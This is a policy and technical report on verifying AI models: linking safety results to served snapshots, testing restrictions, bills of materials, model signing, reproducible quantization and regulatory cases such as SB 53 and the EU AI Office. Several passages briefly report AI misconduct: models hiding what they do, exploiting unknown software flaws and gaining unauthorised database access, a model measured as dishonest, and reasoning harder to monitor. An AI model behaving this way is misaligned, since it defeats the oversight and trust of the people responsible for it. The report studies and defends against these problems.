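A customer can rely on a published safety result only if the report names the exact snapshot that the developer tested, customers can use that snapshot, and someone outside the company can confirm that the API serves it with the same instructions and filters as in the test. Abraham and Bucknall call this connection a chain of custody, a term from criminal evidence. They didn't find a complete chain at any of the nine providers.

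OpenAI's 40-page report on GPT-5 shows why it tends to be hard to link safety scores to a specific model snapshot and policy version. The report gives detailed scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main but doesn't specify which dated API snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced them. OpenAI's usage policy covers the whole service, so readers also can't tell which version of the policy applied to the tested model.

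Anthropic came closest by giving recent models fixed identifiers and stating, in its report on Claude Opus 4.7, that it ran evaluations on the final released snapshot. For some dangerous capabilities, however, it reports the highest score across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to look for danger, but the score doesn't measure the product that customers use. Customers also can't confirm that the API serves the tested snapshot, because the provider itself supplies the model name returned with each answer.

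A STREAM report would identify the version tested, because the standard requires developers to state it. The report can't show whether the service still uses that version, since it doesn't change when the developer updates the service.

The chain can be longer when customers use a company that hosts other developers' models. Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's API doesn't, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two services. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it for another 143 days, until September. Hosts may also use quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and can alter its answers. Of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI disclosed the precision for each model.

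Another host, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a hash, or fingerprint, of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that providers could link evaluations to fixed versions if they wanted to. Replicate's system solves the naming problem, but a customer who can't see the files still has to trust the host to run the ones that match the hash.

Researchers are working on ways to remove that need for trust. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dishonest host could charge for a large model and answer with a cheaper one. Existing checks often use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computer ran a calculation correctly without revealing the private data behind it, but require much more computing power. *TOPLOC* (2025) presents a less demanding method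 that records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it generates text. Another provider can then check whether the model or the prompt was altered, using a fraction of the original computing power. That provider needs a copy of the model, so the method suits open-weight models better than closed ones.

### Contracts that restrict outside testing

Outsiders could partly make up for missing documentation by running the same tests every week and watching for changes. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had contract terms that restrict or might restrict this. Cohere's terms are the clearest, as they forbid using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader terms against using their services to build or support competing products.

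Counting all six together probably overstates the legal obstacle. A university that measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests isn't developing a rival product, and a court might well agree. But a small research group may not want to pay for legal advice on the question, and a provider can cut off access without going to court. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under its terms on competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case shows that companies enforce these terms, but not that they would enforce them against academics.

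Providers with more open documents aren't necessarily more open to testing. Cohere had one of the two best scores but also the most explicit ban on benchmarking. AI21 Labs, DeepSeek and Meta, the three providers whose terms permitted benchmarking, all scored below average.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. However, a provider notified before a test could adjust the model in advance. A safe harbour would also make it harder for providers to stop competitors from copying their models' abilities while claiming to do research, so the definition of a non-commercial tester would be important.

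### When a change should require new tests

Rules on AI often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either term. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but the threshold mainly covers further training, not changes to instructions or filters. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger instead.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
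|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to instructions, filters, tools, routing or computing budget | Record and disclose the change within a set time |

In the water example, a new version of the filter would set off the component trigger, and the company would record the change. If the model improved enough to take over nine of the 20 networks instead of six, the company would have to repeat its full evaluation. Matching the duty to the size of the change seems right, because a company that discovers a way around its filter should fix it the same day without waiting for weeks of testing.

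Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the compliance costs, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They cite as precedents the formal rules for disclosing and re-testing changes in aviation, medicine and medical devices. Products in those fields change far less often than a chatbot's instructions do, so the comparison shows that such rules can work but gives little indication of what they would cost an AI company.

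Most of the burden would depend on where regulators set the limits, and the proposal offers only illustrative ones. A very low limit for drift would make providers update their documents after almost every change, while a very high one would mean that customers rarely hear about changes. Providers could also learn to keep a model's answers to the fixed prompts stable while its other behavior changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or giving some to trusted outsiders in secret, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. A public log of filter changes might also help attackers work out when to try again, so regulators might have to accept a delay before some entries become public.

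## Measurements of model repositories: bills of materials and signatures

Customers of a hosted model usually have to take the provider's word for which version they are using. People who download an open-weight model can check its files directly if the publisher has released something to check them against. An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, and a signature ties the model's files to a publisher. By late 2026 both had working formats and free tools, but public model pages rarely contained enough information for a useful bill of materials, and users usually still had to check signatures manually.

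### What an AI bill of materials contains

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. When somebody finds a flaw in a component, companies can search their SBOMs to see which of their programs use that component. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models and datasets.

Suppose a small company fine-tunes an open-weight model to read invoices. To build the bill of materials, it lists the base model, datasets and software it used. It gives each item a version number and an identifier that a program can look up, and computes a hash of each model file. It then records how the items are related, such as that the new model derives from the base model. Software can do most of this, but staff have to add what no tool can work out from the files, such as where the invoices came from and what the model does badly. The finished bill is a machine-readable file,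 and a shortened version might contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Invoice Reader, version 1.2, released 3 June 2026 |
| Base model | An open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters; exact version and hash |
| Datasets | 40,000 scanned invoices from consenting customers; 5,000 synthetic invoices |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Known limits | Misreads about 1% of printed amounts; not tested on handwriting |
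| File hashes (SHA-256) | Weights: 9f2c…41ab. Tokenizer, which splits text into pieces: 07de…c3f8 |
| Author of the bill | The company that trained the model |

If researchers find a hidden flaw in a base model, a bank that runs 300 models can search its bills of materials for every model derived from it. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), gives a similar example in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026). A company could mark a dataset as out of date and get a list of all the models it needs to retrain.

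The bank can check little besides the hashes if it has only the downloaded files. It cannot tell whether the customers consented or whether the error rate is 1%.

### Two formats and no agreed minimum

The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the software-security non-profit OWASP and the standards body Ecma International, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for ordinary software and later added support for AI. CycloneDX would list the invoice model as a component, with its limits and test results in an attached model card. SPDX would list the model and its datasets as separate items joined by labelled links such as "trained on". This suits models built from a long chain of earlier models, but either format can hold everything in the sample record.

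Deciding which fields a publisher should have to fill in is harder. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of "minimum elements", which cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries wrote with the European Commission. Its seven clusters cover the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Thirteen elements describe each model, including its hash, its licence and how the producer trained it.

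The document also states that its minimum elements are not mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, consider this a serious weakness. They count 48 elements and argue that an optional list can't serve as a baseline. They also find some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for companies to complete consistently, and they criticise the G7 for drafting the list without broad public participation. They propose starting with a smaller set of facts about models and datasets, alongside a full software bill of materials.

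The criticism about open-ended fields is more convincing. A voluntary list can still be widely adopted, because governments and large customers can write it into their contracts. But one supplier could describe its "security controls" in a sentence and another in 20 pages, and software couldn't compare the answers. Friedman and Leiserson warn that if governments require bills before anyone agrees on the contents, companies may collect too little data, or spend money on data that does little to reduce risk.

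The G7 elements add to those for ordinary software, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners also updated in 2026. NCSC New Zealand's notice of the update, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) published* (2026), is dated 31 July. The new text replaces an American list from 2021 and explicitly covers AI software, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires documentation of training data and software components for high-risk systems but, as Friedman and Leiserson point out, not an AIBOM.

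### How complete could a bill for a public model be?

The largest measurement so far is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026). In July 2026, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman collected 2,942,466 public model records and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They then ran a free OWASP tool that generates a CycloneDX bill of materials from each model's public page.

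The researchers made these bills themselves from the public repositories, so the study measures how complete such a bill can be, not how many publishers issue one. A publisher could score badly despite privately giving its customers a thorough bill, or score well without knowing what an AIBOM is.

The OWASP tool scores each bill out of 100. In each of five categories it divides the number of fields present by the number possible and multiplies the result by a weight. It then adds up the categories and applies a penalty if too many important fields are missing:

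Score = penalty factor × sum of (fields present / fields possible × weight)

| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present | Average points before penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required structure | 20 | 100.00% | 20.0 |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40.00% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts, such as name and licence | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External links | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

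The points add up to about 57, and the penalties bring the average score down to 54.31. This average overstates how well the repositories are documented, because every model gets 20 points for the required structure, which consists of items the tool writes itself, such as the bill's format and serial number. Scores ranged from 46.6 for the worst-documented model to 68.7 for the best, a difference of about 22 points.

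The individual fields are more informative.

| Information in the bill | Share of the 97,940 bills |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
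| Intended use, ethical considerations, test metrics | 0.00% |

The tool found no licence for more than a quarter of these models, so a company couldn't tell from the bill of materials whether it was allowed to build on them. Five in six models had no stated limitations.

The zeros are harder to believe, because model cards on Hugging Face often have a section on intended uses, and Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields for most of the popular models they examined. Exactly zero among nearly 98,000 models suggests that the tool missed the information or had no field for it. Some of the empty fields, such as one for a system's degree of autonomy, come from SPDX, although the tool writes CycloneDX. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected which fields appear. The figures for limitations and safety may be too low for the same reason.

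Counting fields can also make documentation look better than it is. Almost every bill of materials had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The invoice company could write "none known" under limits, and the field would probably count as filled in. The published field counts leave out base models and file hashes, two of the most useful entries in the sample record.

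Publishers who document one aspect of a model tend to document others. They stated technical limitations for 49.04% of models with both a linked paper and a named dataset, compared with 7.16% of models with neither. Publishing a paper may not cause better documentation, since research groups that write papers may be more careful. The figures mainly describe text generators, which made up 82,591 of the models.

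The top score went to 269 models. Many were compressed copies that other people had made and uploaded of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A copy can get the top score by carrying over the original model's licence, links and dataset names. The score doesn't show whether the copy's maker changed anything besides compressing the model.

### Signing a model, step by step

A hash in a bill can reveal a damaged download, but it gives little protection against an attacker who controls the download page, because the attacker can replace both the model and the listed hash. Users also can't read a model's weights to see whether someone has tampered with them, which is the reason that Google (2025) gives for signing models. The invoice company would sign its model like this:

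1. **Hash each file.** A program computes a fingerprint of the weights, the tokenizer and every other file. Changing any part of a file produces a different fingerprint.
2. **List the hashes.** The program puts the file names and hashes into one list, called a manifest.
3. **Sign the list.** It uses a private key to create a signature over the manifest. Only the company has the private key, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
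4. **Record the signature.** The company publishes the signature in a separate file beside the model, and may also enter it in a public log.
5. **Verify on download.** The user's program computes the hashes again, compares them with the list, and checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the expected publisher.

If someone replaces only the tokenizer, its hash no longer matches and the check fails, even though the weights are untouched.

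OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model signing software in April 2025, and in June it turned the signature format into a specification that anyone can implement. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. One signature can cover a model's weights, settings and datasets, whatever the model's format or size. The signature is a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

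The specification lets publishers use their existing keys and certificates, but OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a free signing service, because signers don't have to maintain keys or worry about a leak. The signer logs in to Sigstore with an existing account. A certificate authority called Fulcio then issues a certificate for that identity, and a public log called Rekor records the signature. The user's program checks both, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.

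The user still has to know whose signature to expect, so the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the signer's claimed identity and the service that confirms it. Without that step, a stranger could upload an altered copy of a famous model, sign it with a personal account and pass the check. According to Maruseac, several accounts on Hugging Face offer Llama models, but only one belongs to Meta.

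SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for protecting and documenting the process that produces a file. It grades that process by level and provides a format for provenance, a record of the inputs and steps used to make the file. A signature on the invoice model would show that the company released these weights, and a SLSA record could add which training script and datasets produced them. SLSA was written for ordinary software, but Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller noted in *Atlas* (2025) that some developers had begun to use it for fine-tuned models.

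### Who signs models and who checks the signatures

NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. It has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and marks them with a "Signed" badge. To check a signature themselves, users install a free tool, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run one command. Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions download the certificate from the same service as the model, so first-time users still depend on that service being secure.

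Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, has been adding signatures too. Its software signs a model when the publisher uploads it, and Kaggle's servers verify the signature. When Maruseac listed early adopters in July 2026, he named these two hubs but not Hugging Face, which has millions more models.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often users verify signatures, so the best evidence is what common software does by default. NVIDIA's software for running models compares checksums automatically, which catches damaged files, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure for the user. Maruseac describes signature checks in frameworks such as PyTorch as future work. He also asks volunteers to add them to tools like Ollama, which downloads a model automatically the first time a user runs it.

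Companies that run models on many servers face the same gap. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports that signature checks on downloaded models remain manual in such systems. Red Hat sells an add-on that can check a model before it starts, but operators must choose which models it checks. Kliukovkin's proposal to build a check into KServe, a widely used platform for running models, was still under review. Most downloads, including those of signed models, probably go unchecked.

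Computing time doesn't explain this well. Kliukovkin downloaded 140 gigabytes of files, the size of a 70-billion-parameter model, and hashed them in two ways. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, while hashing afterwards added 53.4% because the computer had to read everything from disk again. The test used one machine and didn't include the signature check, which may involve contacting Sigstore's servers.

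Checking a model every time it loads takes more computing time, but it also catches changes made after the download. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has only 1.6 billion parameters. Their system hashes the model on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs it, and was up to 269 times faster than their baseline.

Deciding what to do when a signature is missing is more difficult. If the software only prints a warning, an attacker can delete the signature and the altered model will still run. Kliukovkin's strict setting therefore blocks any model it can't verify. That is the right choice for security, but an operator who turned it on in 2026 couldn't have run any models from publishers who don't sign. Publishers have little reason to sign if nobody checks, so having large hubs sign models at upload, as Kaggle does,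 may be the most practical way to get more models signed.

### What a valid signature doesn't prove

The invoice company could sign a model that misreads a third of all amounts, or a bill of materials that names the wrong datasets, and the signature would still be valid. Signing makes it harder for the company to deny in a later dispute that it published the false statement, but it doesn't help a customer spot the falsehood beforehand.

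An old signature also stays valid. Suppose version 1.2 of the invoice model fixes a serious flaw in version 1.1. Someone who controls the download site could put back version 1.1 with its original signature. Kliukovkin proposes checking the model's name and version as well as the signer, and lists protection against outdated versions as an open question.

Tampering can also happen before anyone signs. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. If a company signs only the final release, its signature will also cover any such sabotage. Signing the versions saved during training would help investigators determine when a file changed.

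### When the running file isn't the signed file

Many people who run models on their own computers use quantized copies, which store the weights at lower precision. Volunteers or small companies usually make these copies from the developer's release. The developer's signature doesn't cover them, because converting a file changes its hash.

An outsider could restore the link by repeating the conversion. If the result matched the published copy exactly, the copy would have to be a faithful conversion of the original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether popular repositories publish enough information to do this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, and excluded two that contained no model weights. For each of the other 198 they looked for four things:

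- the full-precision weights
- the version of the conversion program
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one, which tells the program which weights matter most
- the computing environment, such as the type of processor and the compiler settings.

None of the 198 repositories recorded all four. The weights and calibration data were obtainable for 148, or for 111 if the repository itself had to contain the full-precision file. No repository recorded the environment. GGUF has no field for it, so publishers had no standard way to record it in the file. They could have put it on the model card, but only 19 cards gave even the release number of the conversion program.

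Copies may still be reproducible despite the score of 0 out of 198. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all by one publisher that documents its work unusually well. They matched one file exactly using only what the model cards disclosed. After supplying two missing details, they matched seven on an ordinary PC processor and five on an Arm processor.

One missing detail was the publisher's recipe, which stored some parts of the model at higher precision than the format's name suggested. The other was how the compiler rounds numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. Rounding after the multiplication gives 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. Differences like this can make the conversion program store different weights, so two honest people can produce different files from the same model.

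One compiler setting removed the rounding differences for the formats in the main comparison of two kinds of computer. It changed a standard measure of the model's quality by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. In September 2026 the setting still wasn't the default in llama.cpp, the program most people use for these conversions.

Liu and Tsai recomputed the calibration file from the same text and model, but none of its 186 sets of values exactly matched the published file. When they converted the model with their version, 141 of its 335 parts came out different. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration file itself, not just name the text used to compute it.

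A signature from the person who makes a copy proves only who made it. A dishonest converter could alter the weights and sign the result. Harmless rounding differences make such changes harder to detect, because anyone who compares the copy with a rebuilt one expects some mismatches. Liu and Tsai found that statistical checks caught many random alterations but missed a small targeted one. They therefore favour exact rebuilding, where any alteration produces a different hash.

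Under one proposal, whoever converts a model would sign a list of everything that went into the converted copy: the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the environment, and other files such as the tokenizer. Independent parties would repeat the conversion and post the results in a public log, so ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat it themselves. After a decade of effort, outsiders can exactly rebuild more than 96% of the software packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, which suggests that this approach can work on a large scale. But rebuilding can't help if the original weights were malicious, because a faithful copy will be malicious too.

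OpenSSF plans for version 2 of its signature format to include signed statements about a model's history, such as that model B is a quantized copy of model A. As of July 2026, the group hadn't agreed on how to store multiple statements in one file. One proposal put each statement on its own line, but someone could then delete a line. SLSA records already have general-purpose fields for inputs and build settings, and Liu and Tsai suggest requiring quantization details there. Without those details, nobody could test a signed claim that B comes from A.

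The survey of 198 repositories is stronger evidence than the rebuilding trial, which covered only a few fairly small models, all converted by one publisher. Liu and Tsai's best attempt to rebuild one older file matched only about half of its parts, and they never identified the environment that had produced it. Better records would mainly help with new copies, since publishers may no longer know how they made the old ones.

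### Could hardware vouch for the training?

Quantization takes little enough computation for outsiders to repeat, but training a large model usually takes too much. A customer can't retrain the invoice model to check whether it was trained on the datasets listed in its bill of materials. Several research groups propose that the computer doing the training provide evidence of which datasets were used.

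Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The processor can sign a statement of which program ran there. Atlas, a system that Spoczynski and colleagues built at Intel Labs, uses this environment to document each stage of a model's lifecycle. It hashes the data and models that go in, runs the training in the protected area, hashes what comes out, and signs a record with a key held by the hardware. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so a missing or altered step breaks the chain of hashes. A public log stores the records.

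For the invoice model, the chain could show that training used a file with a certain hash and produced the published weights, without the company having to publish its customers' invoices. This is an advantage over ordinary disclosure, because trade secrets and privacy are two of the main reasons companies give for not describing their data.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning two small language models. In these tests, which they call preliminary, training took less than 8% longer. For a $10 million project such as IBM's Granite 3 8B, a similar overhead could add as much as $800,000, before the cost of setting up the system. No published result shows what Atlas would cost on the thousands of linked processors that frontier developers use, and the researchers list support for distributed training as future work.

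GPUs are the main technical obstacle because they do most of the computation in training large models, while Atlas's protection was built around the CPU. A follow-up paper, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), moves the hashing to the GPU. According to its summary, faster hashing is available now, but hardware attestation and tamper-proof checks depend on future Intel technology. A company could use parts of the design today for a small fine-tuning job, but it isn't ready to document the training of a frontier model.

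Erfan and colleagues describe two other prototypes with similar aims. AIBoMGen writes and signs a bill of materials during training, and Laminator uses protected hardware to back up the claims in a model's documentation. Generating the bill during training seems better than reconstructing it afterwards from a web page, as the OWASP tool does, because the software can record the datasets it actually loads. Liu and Tsai also see a role for protected hardware in quantization, for conversions that outsiders can't reproduce exactly.

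Users of all these systems must trust the company that made the processor. Atlas assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, and it isn't designed to stop physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. Intel also sells the processors that Atlas relies on, so independent tests would be more persuasive than Intel's own. Even perfect hardware can confirm only which file was used in training. If the invoice company describes that file as "invoices from consenting customers", someone still has to check that it contains invoices and ask the customers whether they consented.

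## Case reports: missing documents, enforcement and who writes the standards

Three frontier developers released important models in 2025 without a safety document, and one of them decided not to write one. Transparency scores and grades often miss such gaps because researchers usually read what is online months after the release. Case reports with dates show these gaps, and they also record how a company explains itself when somebody complains. Two laws with fines have since begun to cover some of the same conduct, and developers, governments and the British king have started work on further rules.

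### Three releases in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental, although paying subscribers could use it immediately. It published a six-page model card on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April. Critics pointed to two promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies had agreed to publish reports on significant new models, and in Seoul in May 2024 they had agreed to be open about how they manage severe risks. Google replied that it had tested the model and would publish documentation once the model left the experimental stage. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul promise, and Google said it was keeping its commitments. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November and published its model card the same day.

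OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API on 14 April 2025. It told TechCrunch that it wouldn't publish a separate system card because this wasn't a frontier model. The White House promise covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, and gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. GPT-4.1 was better than the GPT-4 of 2023 but weaker than OpenAI's best reasoning models of 2025, so the promise covered it only if the frontier stayed fixed at GPT-4. The word "current" suggests that the frontier moves as models improve, which supports OpenAI's answer, though a reader in 2023 could reasonably have expected a report on every stronger successor.

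A month later, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and published the model's scores on a new web page of safety results. The page covered problems such as harmful content and made-up facts, but not whether the model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, which a system card would normally discuss.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a model card, although it had committed to share its evaluation results. Safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI criticised the company in public. Both work for competitors, but their complaint was easy to check. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The card appeared on 20 August. It reported that Grok 4 was dishonest 43% of the time on the MASK test, below the 50% limit in xAI's framework at the time. For six weeks, customers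 had been using the model without being able to make that comparison.

| Model | Released | First safety document | Delay | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Model card, 16 April | 22 days | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Scores on a web page, 14 May; no system card | 30 days | It wasn't a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card, 20 August | 42 days | An adviser said tests had taken place |

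The promises lacked a deadline or a clear definition, so each company could dispute whether it had broken them. The cases are good evidence of how voluntary commitments can fail, but not of how often they do, because critics picked these releases for their missing documents. Measuring how often would require a list of every frontier model released that year, with the date of its first safety document.

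By the rough count in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), only twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. IBM isn't among the twelve, although it signed in Seoul and had the highest score on the transparency index. It may have seen little need for a framework because its models are relatively small.

California's SB 53 would now settle parts of these disputes. It requires developers to publish transparency reports by the day of release. It also defines frontier models by a computing threshold, so a company's claim that a model is "not a frontier model" depends on a number that often only the company knows. The law doesn't count it as a release when a developer gives outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company could try to use that exception for an "experimental" version,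 but the argument would be weak for a model that it sells to any subscriber.

### SB 53 in its first year

In February 2026 The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capabilities as high. The group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level in case the model itself misbehaved, such as by hiding what it was doing, and that the company hadn't put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and its tests suggested that this one couldn't.

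The dispute illustrates what happens when a company writes the rule it later has to obey. In the invented framework for attacks on water utilities, the developer might promise extra safeguards for a model that "takes over five networks and works without supervision". If the model takes over six networks but needs occasional help, the developer can say that the promise never applied. A court could reject that reading, but it would have to interpret the company's own words. Companies therefore have a reason to use loose wording, which regulators have a reason to object to before anything goes wrong.

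As of 5 December 2026, there was no public record of a penalty or lawsuit by California's attorney general under SB 53. That is weak evidence that companies complied. The law had been in effect for eleven months, and an investigation can take longer than that. The attorney general also has to learn of a breach before acting on it, and developers keep the unredacted versions of their frameworks. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports in confidence and doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary of them until 2027.

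*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. So far, the public checking has developed less than the companies' part. The report recommends that California build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. It also treats several basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

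The need for those reports has become more pressing. According to Carnegie, models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Under SB 53, whether such an event is a critical safety incident depends partly on the harm that follows. A company may therefore have no duty to report an intrusion that harms nobody, even though it may be the most useful warning a regulator could get.

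### The European Commission's new powers

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it has since issued its guidance on responsibility for risks. As of 5 December, there was no public record of a fine under the AI Act against a provider of such a model. The Commission's AI Office can ask for documents without announcing it, so the public can't tell whether the office has been inactive or working quietly.

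In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access to documents won't be enough, because providers still decide much of what "safe" means and what counts as a conclusive test. In a capability test described in the report on GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI counted the model's refusal to do a dangerous task as a success, because it assumed the model could have done the task.

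Suppose a tester sets 100 dangerous tasks, and the model completes 40, fails at 30 and refuses 30. The score is 40% if refusals count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. OpenAI disclosed that it used the second method, which is more cautious. But two companies could report 40% and 70% for models that behaved identically, and a regulator comparing the figures would draw the wrong conclusion unless it knew how each company counted refusals.

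Her second example is harder to defend on technical grounds. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it released the model anyway, with the model's own good behaviour as the main safeguard. The company could use better measurements to find out how much monitoring ability it had lost, but not to decide how much loss is acceptable.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements. Providers would state what they decided at each point and why, but could still decide as they liked. The Office could then see which companies regularly differ from the rest. This seems a practical addition to the code of practice, because a regulator can't question a choice it doesn't know about. However, companies could answer open-ended questions with a sentence that fits any model, a weakness shared by the G7's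 list for AI bills of materials.

Hungary has suggested going further by placing EU safety teams inside developers' offices. These teams could watch companies make decisions, but they might also come to adopt the company's view, a familiar problem for inspectors who spend years at one site.

### A standards authority run by developers

While regulators were learning to use these laws, the largest American developers began planning their own standards body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory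 organisation for American brokers.

Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the group's tentative name and explains that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order didn't win enough support within the administration.

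The most detailed account in print is in Chinese. Li Jia (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push Ahead With AI Safety Organisation*, summarises The Information's reporting for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The authority would have four main tasks:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
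- accrediting independent audit organisations and their auditors.

The third task could have prevented some of the arguments of 2025. If a common rule had made model cards due on the day anyone outside the company could use a model, Google and xAI could have said little in their defense. The fourth task could help developers in Illinois find qualified auditors for their annual audits.

In late September, the founders also hadn't agreed whether the authority should test models itself or leave testing to the federal testing office at NIST, which some of them thought had too few resources. They hadn't settled who could join, either. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected in the first round of evaluations, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The authority itself would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation.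 Stan adds that nobody had set out what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. As of 5 December 2026, there was no public record of a launch.

The comparison with FINRA is generous, given the powers the planned authority lacks. A developer that disliked one of the authority's decisions could apparently leave. FINRA is a private organisation, but American law requires brokers who deal with the public to join an organisation of this kind, and in practice that means FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules. FINRA can fine a firm or bar it from the business, and the firm can appeal to the SEC.

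### Expertise, speed and self-interest

Supporters of an industry body argue first that people and equipment are scarce. Hassabis argued that it would need large funding, mostly from companies, to attract good engineers and pay for the computing power that large tests need. Carnegie's writers, who favour public checks, also accept that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. Industry can also move faster than formal standards bodies. The European committees took more than three years to publish their first standard for the AI Act, and developers replaced their leading models several times in that period.

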